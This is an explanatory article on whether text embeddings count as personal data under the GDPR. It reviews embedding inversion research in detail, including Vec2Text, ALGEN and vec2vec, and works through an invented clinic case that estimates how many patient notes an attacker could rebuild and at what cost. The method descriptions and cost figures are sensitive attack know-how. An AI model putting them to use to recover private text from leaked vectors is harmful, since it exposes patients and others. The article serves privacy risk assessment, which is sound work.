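# Text embeddings and personal data: whether vectors made from text should be governed like the text itself

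## Text embeddings and the claim that they are as sensitive as text

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a passage of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Programmers use embeddings to search documents by meaning, group related texts, recommend articles and sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They also often use them to give a chatbot access to an organisation's files.

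Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, rebuilt short passages word for word from their embeddings and concluded that embeddings need the same protection as the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. The sample in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for programmers, begins −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.000045, −0.0240. An organisation might therefore store embeddings, or give them to a partner, with less care than it would take over the text. Anyone who stores embeddings of letters, medical notes or personnel files has to decide whether to accept the paper's conclusion.

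### How an embedding works

The program that does the computing is an embedding model. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps the whole sequence to one vector, the mathematical name for an ordered list of numbers. In the notation of Morris and colleagues, the model is a function φ from sequences of n tokens, drawn from a vocabulary V, to vectors of d real numbers:

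φ: Vⁿ → ℝᵈ, with e = φ(x)

Here x is the text, e is its embedding, and d is the length of the embedding, which is the same however long the text is. By default, the smaller of OpenAI's two third-generation models returns 1,536 numbers and the larger returns 3,072, whether the text is a three-word message or a document of the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. With the smaller model, a 30-token note gets about fifty numbers per token, while a document of the maximum length gets about one number for every five tokens. A long report therefore has to be compressed in a way that a short note does not.

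Suppose a model returned only three numbers, and produced these vectors for three entries in a clinic's diary:

- "Chest pain since Monday, wants an earlier slot": a = (2, 2, 1)
- "Tightness in the chest, hopes to come in sooner": b = (2, 1, 2)
- "Renew the staff parking permit": c = (2, −2, −1)

The usual way of comparing two vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

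cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors place by place and adding the results. For a and b that gives 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each the square root of the sum of the squares. All three vectors have length 3, since 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. So the similarity of the two chest entries is 8/9, or 0.89, close to the maximum of 1 for vectors that point the same way. For the chest pain and the parking permit, the dot product is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 and the similarity is −0.11. The two chest entries share hardly any words apart from "chest", but the model still gives them similar vectors, which is what makes embeddings useful for search.

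OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, as is common. The cosine of two embeddings is then just their dot product, because the denominator in the cosine formula is 1. Ranking embeddings by straight-line distance also gives the same order as ranking them by cosine, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice their cosine.

### From documents to a searchable store

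Many organisations encounter embeddings through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the question before a language model writes the answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, describes these steps.

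The operator first cuts the reference documents into short passages called chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can split an idea between two chunks. A more careful method uses a language model to find where the subject changes. The embedding model then computes a vector for each chunk, and the operator puts the vectors into a vector database, which returns the entries closest to a query. When a user types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. The search component finds the nearest stored vectors, and the system pastes the matching chunks into the prompt.

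That final step needs the text itself, so the system must keep the text somewhere, along with a way to get from each vector back to its chunk. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes two arrangements, in which the database holds either the chunks alongside the vectors or links to chunks stored elsewhere. The products on the market allow both. An entry in Qdrant's database has an ID, a vector and a "payload" of further data. Pinecone, another database company, advises customers in *Manage RAG documents* to begin each chunk's ID with the ID of the document it came from. This is sensible, but it can put personal data in the IDs. If a hospital names its files after patients and uses the filenames as document IDs, the patients' names are stored with the vectors.

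### Two hosted services that are easy to confuse

An organisation can run the embedding model and the database on its own machines, but many rent one or both. Renting the model exposes very different data from renting the database.

An embedding interface receives the text itself. A customer of OpenAI, for example, sends the text and the name of the model, and OpenAI returns the vector. OpenAI therefore receives the text whether or not anyone could recover it from the vector.

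The host of a vector database may receive only vectors. In the arrangement Morris and colleagues describe, the data owner sends only embeddings to the database company, the server answers a search with the index number of the matching document, and the owner looks up that document on its own side. Whether a vector can be turned back into text matters only for a host in this position, or for someone who copies the host's data.

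A company that hosts a vector database may also receive the text itself. Pinecone's customers can either upload vectors computed elsewhere or use "integrated embedding", in which they upload text and Pinecone produces the vectors, both for the stored documents and for every later search. Pinecone's *text-embedding-3-large* describes an arrangement in which Pinecone embeds customers' text with an OpenAI model through Microsoft Azure, so readable documents go to Pinecone and then to Microsoft's cloud.

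Customers can also attach metadata to a record, which are extra fields used to filter searches. Pinecone allows 40 kilobytes of metadata per record, enough for a couple of hundred copies of a 30-token note. One of its upload methods, `upsert_records()`, automatically copies the full source text into the metadata, and customers cannot switch this off. An employee wrote about this because a customer had run into the 40-kilobyte limit, and privacy did not come up. The suggested workaround is to request the embedding in a separate call, then upload the vector with metadata the customer selects. This keeps the text out of the stored record, but Pinecone still receives the text in order to embed it.

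An assurance that "we only store embeddings" needs to be checked against the stored records. If the text is stored with the vector, a thief can read it directly, so the research on reconstructing text from vectors is irrelevant.

### The legal terms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name, a patient number, or a set of facts that fits only one individual can identify someone. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which does not relate to any identified or identifiable person, so the regulation's rights, such as access and erasure, do not cover it.

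Almost anything might identify somebody given unlimited effort, so the regulation counts only the "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means qualifies depends on the cost of identifying a person, the time needed, the technology available and likely to develop, and the law. The means can be those of other people as well as the organisation holding the data.

The regulation covers pseudonymised data, which is personal data that can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately. For example, a clinic might replace names with numbers and store the list that matches them elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, holds in its draft guidelines on anonymisation (EDPB, 2026) that the same data may be anonymous for one holder and not for another. It also accepts that the link between information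 and a person need not be obvious and may take some processing to establish. On that view, a list of numbers is not anonymous merely because nobody can read it at sight.

The controller of personal data is the organisation that decides why and how to use it, and a processor is one that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A database company that stores a client's customer records is normally a processor. A university that obtains a copy for its own research is a controller in its own right if the copy is personal data.

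Health data is treated more strictly under Article 9 of the regulation, which prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. One exception covers care provided by people under a duty of professional secrecy. The category is wide and includes information that a patient gives when registering for health care, so a diary entry at a clinic can fall within it even if it mentions no illness.

Derived data, a term the regulation does not define, is data computed or inferred from other data, such as a credit score, the template a face-recognition system makes from a photograph, or an embedding.

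The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the definition of personal data. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### One claim that is really three

Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of all or part of a text from its embedding. Morris and colleagues built a program called Vec2Text that does this by repeatedly drafting a text, embedding the draft, comparing the result with the target vector and correcting the draft. In its most successful test, it reproduced 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Based on such results, Morris and colleagues write that embeddings present "the same threats to privacy" as the text behind them, and recommend protecting embeddings "technically and perhaps legally"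 as one would protect the raw text.

Ordinary practice has not always started from the claim that embeddings are as sensitive as text. OpenAI tells customers in its guide that they may share their embeddings online because they own their inputs and outputs, but that they must make sure their input breaks no law. This answer deals only with ownership, and doesn't address what a stranger can learn about a patient from a vector.

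The recommendation of Morris and colleagues runs together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The text is recoverable from the vectors.
- The vectors are legally personal data.
- The same precautions should apply to the vectors as to the text.

How much of a text can be recovered from its embedding is an empirical question. A method may recover a whole sentence, or only a surname and a garbled diagnosis, and one that works on 32 tokens may not work on 3,000.

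Whether text can be recovered from an embedding does not by itself determine the embedding's legal status. Someone might perfectly reconstruct a bus timetable from its embedding and find no personal data in it. A vector that no one has managed to invert may still relate to a particular patient, because the ID stored with it leads to her file. The paper contains no legal analysis, so its "perhaps" is appropriate.

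The German authorities have come closer to a legal answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz requires a legal basis for processing personal data in a vector database, and it applies people's rights of access, correction and erasure to any personal data there. However, the system in its main scenario stores the text chunks alongside the vectors, and a database of readable text about people clearly contains personal data. The guidance does not settle the harder question of whether a database without the text does too.

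Someone could accept both of the other claims and still doubt that text and vectors need the same precautions. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security, so two forms of the same information may warrant different measures. Conversely, a company might have commercial reasons to protect the embeddings of its unpublished contracts as strictly as the contracts themselves, even if they contain no personal data.

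### The clinic

An invented case can show how the three claims apply to particular people and companies. A clinic in the EU has 50,000 appointment notes of about 30 tokens each. A typical note might read: "Ines Varga, knee still swollen after surgery, asks for Dr Holm, mornings only, call her daughter's number to confirm." The notes are this short because Morris and colleagues ran one of their tests on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens.

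The clinic wants its staff to be able to search by meaning, so that a search for "post-operative complications" finds the note about Ms Varga's knee. It sends every note to an embedding provider, A, and stores the resulting vectors with a database host, B, each under a random record number. The clinic keeps the notes themselves on its machines, with a list that matches record numbers to notes. Later it gives a copy of the vectors to an independent research group, C, which wants to study how requests for appointments cluster.

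| Party | Notes | Vectors | Record numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the list matching them to notes |
| Embedding provider A | Yes, on the way through | Yes, it computes them | No |
| Database host B | No | Yes | Yes, without the list |
| Research group C | No | Yes | No |
| Thief who copies B's store | No | Yes | Yes, without the list |

The notes come to about 1.5 million tokens, which would cost around three US cents to embed at the price OpenAI lists for its smaller model. With 1,536 numbers per note, B's store holds 77 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 300 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

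When a receptionist runs a search, the words she types go to A, which returns a vector. The clinic sends the vector to B, which returns the record numbers of the nearest entries, and the clinic's computer fetches the notes. A therefore receives the searches as well as the notes, and a search may well contain a patient's name.

The clinic is the controller of the notes, and A is its processor. Neither needs to invert the vectors, because the clinic can look up the note behind any vector and A received the text itself. The dispute over embeddings concerns the parties that never had the text. B works under a contract with the clinic. C is independent and has no interest in who the patients are. A thief who broke into B's systems would get the same vectors and record numbers that B had, and may well want to identify the patients.

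## Measuring how much text can be recovered from an embedding

The database host, the research group and the thief all have vectors of the clinic's notes but not the notes. Since 2020, researchers have been testing how much text someone in that position could recover, and their methods have progressed from recovering individual words to recovering whole passages. Their success rates range from almost nothing to 92%. Much of that variation comes from which texts they chose and how extensively they searched, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

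### Words without their order

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the set of words in a sentence, but not their order, from its embedding. They ran 200,000 sentences from a collection of books through an embedding model, then trained a second model to predict each sentence's words from its vector. They could not simply embed every possible sentence and look for a match, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 10¹⁴³ sequences of 32 words. They tested the second model on the vectors of 100,000 other sentences.

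This attack only requires sending text to the embedding model and receiving vectors, as any customer of a hosted embedding service can. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

Song and Raghunathan scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that were in the sentence with the share of the sentence's words that the attack found. On a scale of 0 to 100, the better of their two versions of the attack scored between 55 and 74, depending on the embedding model. Training the attack on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the scores by only two to five points, so an attacker would not have needed text much like the victim's.

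Those scores make the attacks seem more serious than they were. Li, Xu and Song (2023) reran the attacks in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* and found that they mostly recovered words such as "the", "to" and "I". The attacks recovered fewer than 3% of named entities (people, places and organisations). They also did not recover word order. As Li and colleagues point out, someone who knows only that a sentence contains "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" does not know who likes whom.

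### Whole sentences from a trained decoder

To recover sentences instead of word lists, Li and colleagues used a decoder, a model that writes text one token at a time. They fed it the vector where the first word would normally go and trained it to reproduce the sentence the vector was made from. They tested the method on five embedding models with two sets of sentences, one of everyday chat, averaging 12 words per sentence, and one based on Wikipedia, averaging 18.

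The decoder recovered about 40% of the named entities in the chat and about 15% in the Wikipedia material. It recovered the gist better than the details. One chat sentence came from an environmental activist who liked plants and hiking, and a reconstruction included the words "I love plants and have a love for hiking". The decoder missed the city's name in seven of ten attempts to reconstruct a question about the population of Fresno, although most of the results were still questions about a city's population.

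Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Their F1 scores for the decoder were within about one point of the originals, and their named-entity recovery was up to five points lower. The older word-set method did much better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia material, it beat the decoder's F1 score for all five embedding models but found at most 3% of the named entities, compared with 12% to 17% for the decoder. The decoder's clear advantage was therefore in recovering names, which matters more for privacy than the number of words recovered.

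### How Vec2Text works

Li and colleagues' decoder produces one answer and stops. Vec2Text, the program that Morris and colleagues built, tests each answer against the vector and revises it. This is possible because anyone who can query the embedding model can embed a guess and measure how close it comes. With φ for the embedding model and e for the vector under attack, the program looks for

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

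or, in words, the text x whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e.

The search starts with a guess from an inverter, a model that Morris and colleagues trained on millions of pairs of texts and vectors. Vec2Text embeds the guess, then gives a second model, the corrector, the guess's text and vector, the target vector, and the difference between the two vectors. The corrector writes a new draft and the cycle repeats, for up to 50 rounds in the published tests. In its most thorough setting, Vec2Text works on several drafts at once and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target.

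Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, an artist born in Germany, whose name was already correct in the first draft.

| Draft | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Round 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
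| Round 4 (correct) | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third draft lacked only a comma. The second got the day and the town wrong but still had a similarity of 0.99, so an attacker cannot rely on a high similarity to confirm a draft's details. But two texts hardly ever share a vector, so an attacker whose draft reaches a similarity of exactly 1 can be confident that it matches the original, even without having seen the original.

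Li and colleagues had noted that an embedding model can in principle give different texts the same vector, which would rule out perfect inversion. Morris and colleagues found that very few of their reconstructions came close to the target vector while differing in wording from the original text. A vector also has ample room for a short text. A vector of 1,536 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, takes up about 49,000 bits, while 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 need only about 500.

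Most of the success comes from re-embedding the drafts. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that revised its drafts without embedding them. The opening guess hardly mattered. When Morris and colleagues started the program from the word "the" repeated 32 times, it did almost as well after 20 rounds as when it started from the inverter's guess.

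### What Vec2Text recovered

The main measure is exact match, the share of test texts that a method reproduces completely. Morris and colleagues tested two embedding models: GTR-base, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the predecessor of its third-generation models. They trained separate versions of Vec2Text for short and long passages. The last column of the table gives the token-level F1 score after the widest search, which carries several drafts forward.

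| Embedding model | Length in tokens | Exact match, first guess | Exact match, 50 corrections | Exact match, 50 corrections and wider search | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002 | about 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 84 |

The wider search at least doubled the exact matches every time. Passage length had an even larger effect. Exact match for ada-002 fell from 60.9% to 8% as the passages grew from 32 tokens to 81. But a token F1 of 84 means most of the words in the longer passages were still recovered, and a passage with a dozen wrong tokens can easily reveal a diagnosis.

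These conditions were favourable because the test passages came from the same collections as the training passages. On other material, the results again depended heavily on length. Vec2Text exactly reproduced 66% of a set of Quora questions that averaged 16 tokens. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, its token F1 was 52.

The test closest to the clinic's situation used real hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database without patients' names, to which other researchers had added fake names. Morris and colleagues cut the notes to 32 tokens, kept only those containing a name, and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly. Its first guess alone had recovered 11% of the full names.

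Reconstructions of the other 74% of notes were often close to the originals. One changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but still described an intubated infant. The inverter was least accurate on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". It had been trained on Wikipedia, so an attacker who trained one on clinical text would probably recover text more accurately.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reran the tests with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had published. They got 94.0% exact matches for GTR-base at 32 tokens, against the original 92.0%, and 8.1% for ada-002 at 81 tokens, against 8.0%. They could not check the original 60.9% for ada-002 at 32 tokens because the version trained on 32-token passages was not public. Using the version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, they got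 4.8% exact matches on 32-token passages.

Seputis and colleagues conclude that Vec2Text works best on texts about as long as those it trained on, but they have no clear explanation for its severe drop in performance on the 32-token passages. Length cannot be the only cause, because the same 128-token version rebuilt the much shorter Quora questions almost perfectly. One possible reason, which they do not test, is that the 32-token passages were longer texts cut off partway, while the questions were complete. If so, the clinic's short, complete notes resemble the questions more than the cut-off passages.

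The results were often weaker than the published ones on unfamiliar collections. Token F1 was 43 for biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, compared with the 60 that Morris and colleagues reported. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used unreleased versions of the inverter. They also found that some of the original samples contained as few as 90 texts.

They also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of strength. The version of Vec2Text for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The version for GTR-base recovered none. A string can therefore be recoverable even if it has no meaning. However, each password was embedded on its own, so the result does not show whether the phone number of Ms Varga's daughter could be recovered from the middle of a 30-token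 note.

### Two commercial models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. For each model, they trained a new inverter and corrector on 8.8 million web passages, each cut to at most 128 tokens. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. They allowed up to five rounds of correction, with one draft per round, and ignored capitalization and stray spaces when deciding whether a reconstruction matched the original.

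| Test texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related prompts are chatbot instructions and questions that contain a word such as "symptom" or "patient". They are not clinical notes. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that many follow stock patterns, which may help explain the high score. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the study did not count how many names or numbers were recovered.

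Exact match is also a strict measure, because any change in wording counts as a failure. In one published example, a question about "the best practices" for managing a remote team came back as a question about "some best practices". In another, the attack turned a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into one about its symptoms and treatment, and a reader would still know what the writer was worried about.

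Comparing the 47.4% with the earlier 92% does not show that newer embedding models are safer. Both studies tested GTR-base, and its exact-match rate on Wikipedia text was 92% in the earlier study and 9% in the later one. Since the embedding model was the same, the gap comes from the attack and the choice of texts. Morris and colleagues ran ten times as many corrections with a wider search, and without the wider search their rate drops to 41%. They also trained and tested on 32-token passages from the same collection. Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages that were mostly much longer than their test texts, and took the test texts from elsewhere. They also used a looser matching rule, which, if anything, raises their rates and narrows the gap.

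The 66% on Quora questions is a better comparison because the questions were about as long as the 2026 prompts, and in both cases an inverter trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens attacked an OpenAI model. However, the earlier test searched much more. Seputis and colleagues worked out from the code that it used 50 rounds with eight drafts, compared with five rounds with one draft in 2026. More searching might raise the 2026 figures considerably. In the 2026 study, both commercial models were easier to invert than the older GTR-base in every category.

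### What an inverter costs to train

For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes trained the inverter for 13 hours and 5 minutes and the corrector for 48 hours and 28 minutes on five graphics processors (GPUs), a total of about 61.5 hours, or 308 GPU-hours. They don't report a cost, but at an assumed price of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs would cost roughly $310 to $620.

The attacker also has to pay for embeddings. If the 8.8 million training passages average 70 tokens, embedding all 616 million tokens would cost about $12 at OpenAI's price for the small model. Embedding the inverter's first guess for each passage would cost about another $12. On these assumptions, the total is well under $1,000.

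An attacker needs to train the models only once. They then work on any vector from the same embedding model, whether it came from a clinic or a law firm. For GTR-base and ada-002, the attacker can skip the training because Morris and colleagues put trained models online. Elaasar and Lopes released their code but not their trained models. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training.

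The quick form of the attack is also cheap to run. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 55 minutes on one GPU to process 800 texts with five rounds of correction. At that rate, the clinic's 50,000 notes would take about 57 hours and cost $60 to $115 in GPU rental, plus a little for embeddings. Fifty rounds of correction with eight drafts would cost many times more, but an attacker could run the quick search on every note and the thorough one only on notes that looked interesting.

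### Longer texts and newer embedding models

Morris and colleagues did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, although many embedding models accept thousands. Longer texts are likely to lose more of their wording, because a vector has to compress them more and embedding models are not trained to preserve wording.

*Rep2Text* (2025) gives some idea of how much text can be recovered as the input gets longer. It reconstructs text from a language model's internal state at the last token, which is a single vector, like an embedding, but not the output of an embedding model. On a scale of 0 to 1, the word overlap between original and reconstruction fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and stayed there at 256. The score for topic accuracy was still 0.68 at 256 tokens, which matters because the topic may be the most sensitive part of a text such as a long psychiatric report.

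But search systems usually embed chunks of text rather than whole reports, and short chunks are easier to reconstruct than long ones. Shortening the chunks to make search more precise therefore also makes inversion easier.

Evidence on the latest open embedding models is thinner. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports token accuracies of 77% to 81% for jina-embeddings-v3, EmbeddingGemma-300m and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Its method fills in all the words of a text in parallel and does not re-embed drafts. Token accuracy is far more lenient than exact match. If each token in a 30-token note had an independent 81% chance of being right, the whole note would be right about once in 500 attempts.

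For the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the only source is an individual developer's description of a trained inverter, *Qwen3 T5 Inversion Model*, which gives 8 exact matches in 200 and a token F1 of 64. These figures appear to be for a first guess without corrections, so they may understate how much text can be recovered. In Morris and colleagues' test of GTR-base, the first guess had a token F1 of 67 and no exact matches, but corrections with the wider search raised exact matches to 92%.

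### The clinic's notes

If provider A uses text-embedding-3-small, any estimate has to rely on a rate from a different experiment, because none of these studies tested that model on appointment notes.

| Source of the rate | Exact match | Notes recovered, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seputis and colleagues: ada-002, 32-token passages, inverter trained on longer ones | 4.8% | 2,400 |
| Elaasar and Lopes: text-embedding-3-small, general prompts, five corrections | 24.5% | 12,250 |
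| Morris and colleagues: GTR-base, hospital notes of 32 tokens | 26.0% | 13,000 |
| Morris and colleagues: ada-002, inverter trained on similar 32-token passages | 60.9% | 30,450 |

That gives about 2,400 to 30,000 complete notes. This estimate assumes that the attacker can query the embedding model and that the clinic has not altered the vectors, for example by adding noise or rounding the numbers. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known reconstruction attack needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors.

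Where the result falls in the range depends mostly on whether the attacker trains on short texts that resemble the notes and on how long the search runs, neither of which the clinic controls. Suitable training texts may not be hard to get, since a language model can write any number of invented appointment notes. I would therefore plan for the upper half of the range.

Names are easier to recover than whole notes. If the hospital-note result applied here, the attacker would recover the patient's full name from about 44,600 of the 50,000 notes. Without corrections to the first guess, the number would be about 5,400.

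A recovered note can also fail the exact-match test and still reveal sensitive details. "Ines Varga, knee swollen after surgery, wants Dr Holm, mornings only" would fail, although it names the patient, her doctor and her operation. So would "Ines Vargas, shoulder still swollen", which points to a different person with a different complaint. An attacker can identify the complete notes by their similarity of 1, but has to guess which details are right in the rest, and may attach a diagnosis to someone who was never a patient.

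## What an attacker needs, and what can be learnt without recovering the text

The estimate of 2,400 to 30,000 complete notes assumes that the attacker can send text to the embedding model that produced the clinic's vectors. This is usually possible, but researchers have also attacked vectors from models they could not query, with weaker results. An attacker can learn some things from a vector without reconstructing the text.

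### Four levels of access

Every attacker here has a copy of the vectors. What matters is what else they have.

| Besides the vectors | When an attacker would have it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The organisation uses a model that anyone can download, such as GTR-base |
| Unlimited queries to the model | The organisation uses a commercial model that anyone can pay for, or a downloadable one |
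| Some of the texts, matched to their vectors | Part of the text has leaked, or the attacker wrote some of it |
| Nothing | The organisation keeps its model private and no text has leaked |

Many organisations use the same few public models, so an attacker can usually send unlimited queries to the model that made the vectors. For instance, the thief could buy the same service from Provider A that the clinic buys. Elaasar and Lopes assume this kind of attacker, who can embed any text but cannot see inside the model.

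The attacker also has to know which model to query. The length of the vectors narrows the choice, because text-embedding-3-small and ada-002 return 1,536 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and GTR-base 768. The attacker can then try the remaining models, since only the right one should yield drafts whose vectors come very close to the target.

An attacker without the vectors may still be able to identify the embedding model behind a search system. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, the attacker queries a system that searches public documents and compares the results with those that 13 candidate models would return. Of 7,433 generated questions, 1,249 distinguished the models when the system returned three documents per question, and 4,547 did when it returned five. The attacker must be able to embed the same documents, so the attack would not work on the clinic's private notes.

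An attacker who has the embedding model's weights can run it without paying a provider or leaving a record with one. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack that used the weights to recover nearly all of the text. However, that attack inverted word embeddings, which give each token its own vector, and a single vector for a whole passage is much harder to invert.

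Vec2Text needs days of training for each embedding model, but some later attacks need none, so an attacker could start on a new model the day it goes on sale. ZSinvert, a 2025 method described in *Embedding Inference Attack*, has a general-purpose language model write a rough draft, then paraphrases and corrects it, guided by similarity to the target vector. Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues, scores candidate sentences with the attacker's own embedding model. As it runs, it learns from queries how to convert that model's vectors into the victim's.

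### A few texts with their vectors

Even if the clinic used a private model, an attacker might have some notes paired with their vectors, perhaps because someone had uploaded part of the collection with the text in the metadata.

Huang and colleagues used such pairs to build a stand-in for the hidden model. They took a public embedding model and trained an extra layer so that its vectors for the leaked texts matched the leaked vectors. They then trained a decoder on the stand-in's output and applied it to the real vectors. They measured success by Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. With 8,000 leaked pairs from a question-and-answer dataset, their attack scored 22 against ada-002, compared with 14 for a decoder trained only on the leaked pairs.

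The results on hospital notes look much more serious. Using 4,000 leaked pairs and the first sentence of each note, the attack recovered 99% of ages, 79% of diseases and 79% of symptoms. The simpler decoder recovered 8%, 19% and 22%. The patient's sex was easier to recover. The attack found it 99% of the time and the simpler decoder 95%.

These figures may be too high, because variants of the test notes may have slipped into the training data. The published reconstructions differ from the originals by only a synonym or two, such as "past" for "history" or "woman" for "female", which is surprising given the low Rouge-L scores elsewhere in the study. Huang and colleagues had enlarged their training data with variants that a language model wrote under a two-word limit, so leaked variants of the test notes would produce the same pattern. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies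 on the 79%.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needed fewer pairs. They first trained a decoder to turn vectors from their own embedding model into text, using 150,000 public texts and nothing from the victim. They then used the leaked pairs to convert the victim's vectors into their own model's vectors. If the rows of E_V are the leaked vectors and the rows of E_A are the attacker's vectors for the same texts, the conversion is the matrix W that makes E_V W as close as possible to E_A:

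W = E_V⁺ E_A

Here E_V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E_V, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. The attacker calculates W once by ordinary linear regression, then multiplies each stolen vector by it and passes the result to the decoder.

| Leaked pairs | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| None (random vectors) | 7 |
| 1 | about 10 |
| 30 | above 20 |
| 1,000, against ada-002 or text-embedding-3-large | 41 |
| Attacker's own vectors, no conversion needed | 54 |

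With a single pair, W turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same vector, the one for the leaked text. The decoder then has almost nothing to distinguish one note from another, so the attack has little chance of success. Chen and colleagues describe it as partially successful, but a score of 10 is close to the score for random vectors.

The result with 1,000 pairs is more worrying. Vec2Text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored below 20 on every model tested. But ALGEN recovered names and numbers poorly. On OpenAI's vectors, its F1 score for named entities, which here included dates and quantities, was 22 out of 100. When the victim's texts and the decoder's training texts came from different collections, its Rouge-L score against ada-002 fell to 19.

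Chen and colleagues also trained decoders for French, German and Spanish. Against ada-002, the French decoder scored 23 and the Spanish decoder 21, close to the 24 for English on the same collection. The German decoder scored 10, but it also did badly on the attacker's own vectors, so the low score doesn't show that German text is safer.

The English decoder often produced English when given vectors made from French text. A French phrase for an organic compound containing only carbon came back as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Such output scores almost nothing on word-overlap measures, but an English-speaking attacker can learn from it roughly what the text meant. A clinic that writes its notes in another language should not rely on that to protect them.

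### Vectors alone

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assumed an attacker with no leaked text and no access to the victim's model. Their method, vec2vec, relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar ways, though with different orientations. Notes about knees lie near notes about hips and far from notes about parking permits, whichever model produced the vectors.

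vec2vec learns to translate vectors from the unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use. During training, it has to meet three conditions. The translated vectors must be hard to tell apart from real ones, a vector translated there and back must return to its starting point, and the similarities between vectors must survive the translation. The two models never have to embed the same text.

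Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million vectors from each model, made from questions and Wikipedia-based answers. They then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether each translation was closer to the same text's true vector in the second model than to the vectors of 8,191 other texts. Across pairs of the five text-only models in the main test, this was true in 82% to 100% of cases.

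Accuracy depended on how many vectors the attacker had. For one pair of models, it was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model but 1% with 10,000. The clinic's store of 50,000 vectors might therefore be just large enough. But the attacker in that test also had a million vectors from the known model, made from the same kind of text. On hospital records, the translators trained on Wikipedia material had accuracies from 1% to 60% between models with different underlying architectures.

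*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) does the translation with much less computation. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, and uses the matches to find a linear map between the two models. It used about 60,000 vectors and ran on an ordinary processor, and its alignment was at least as good as vec2vec's.

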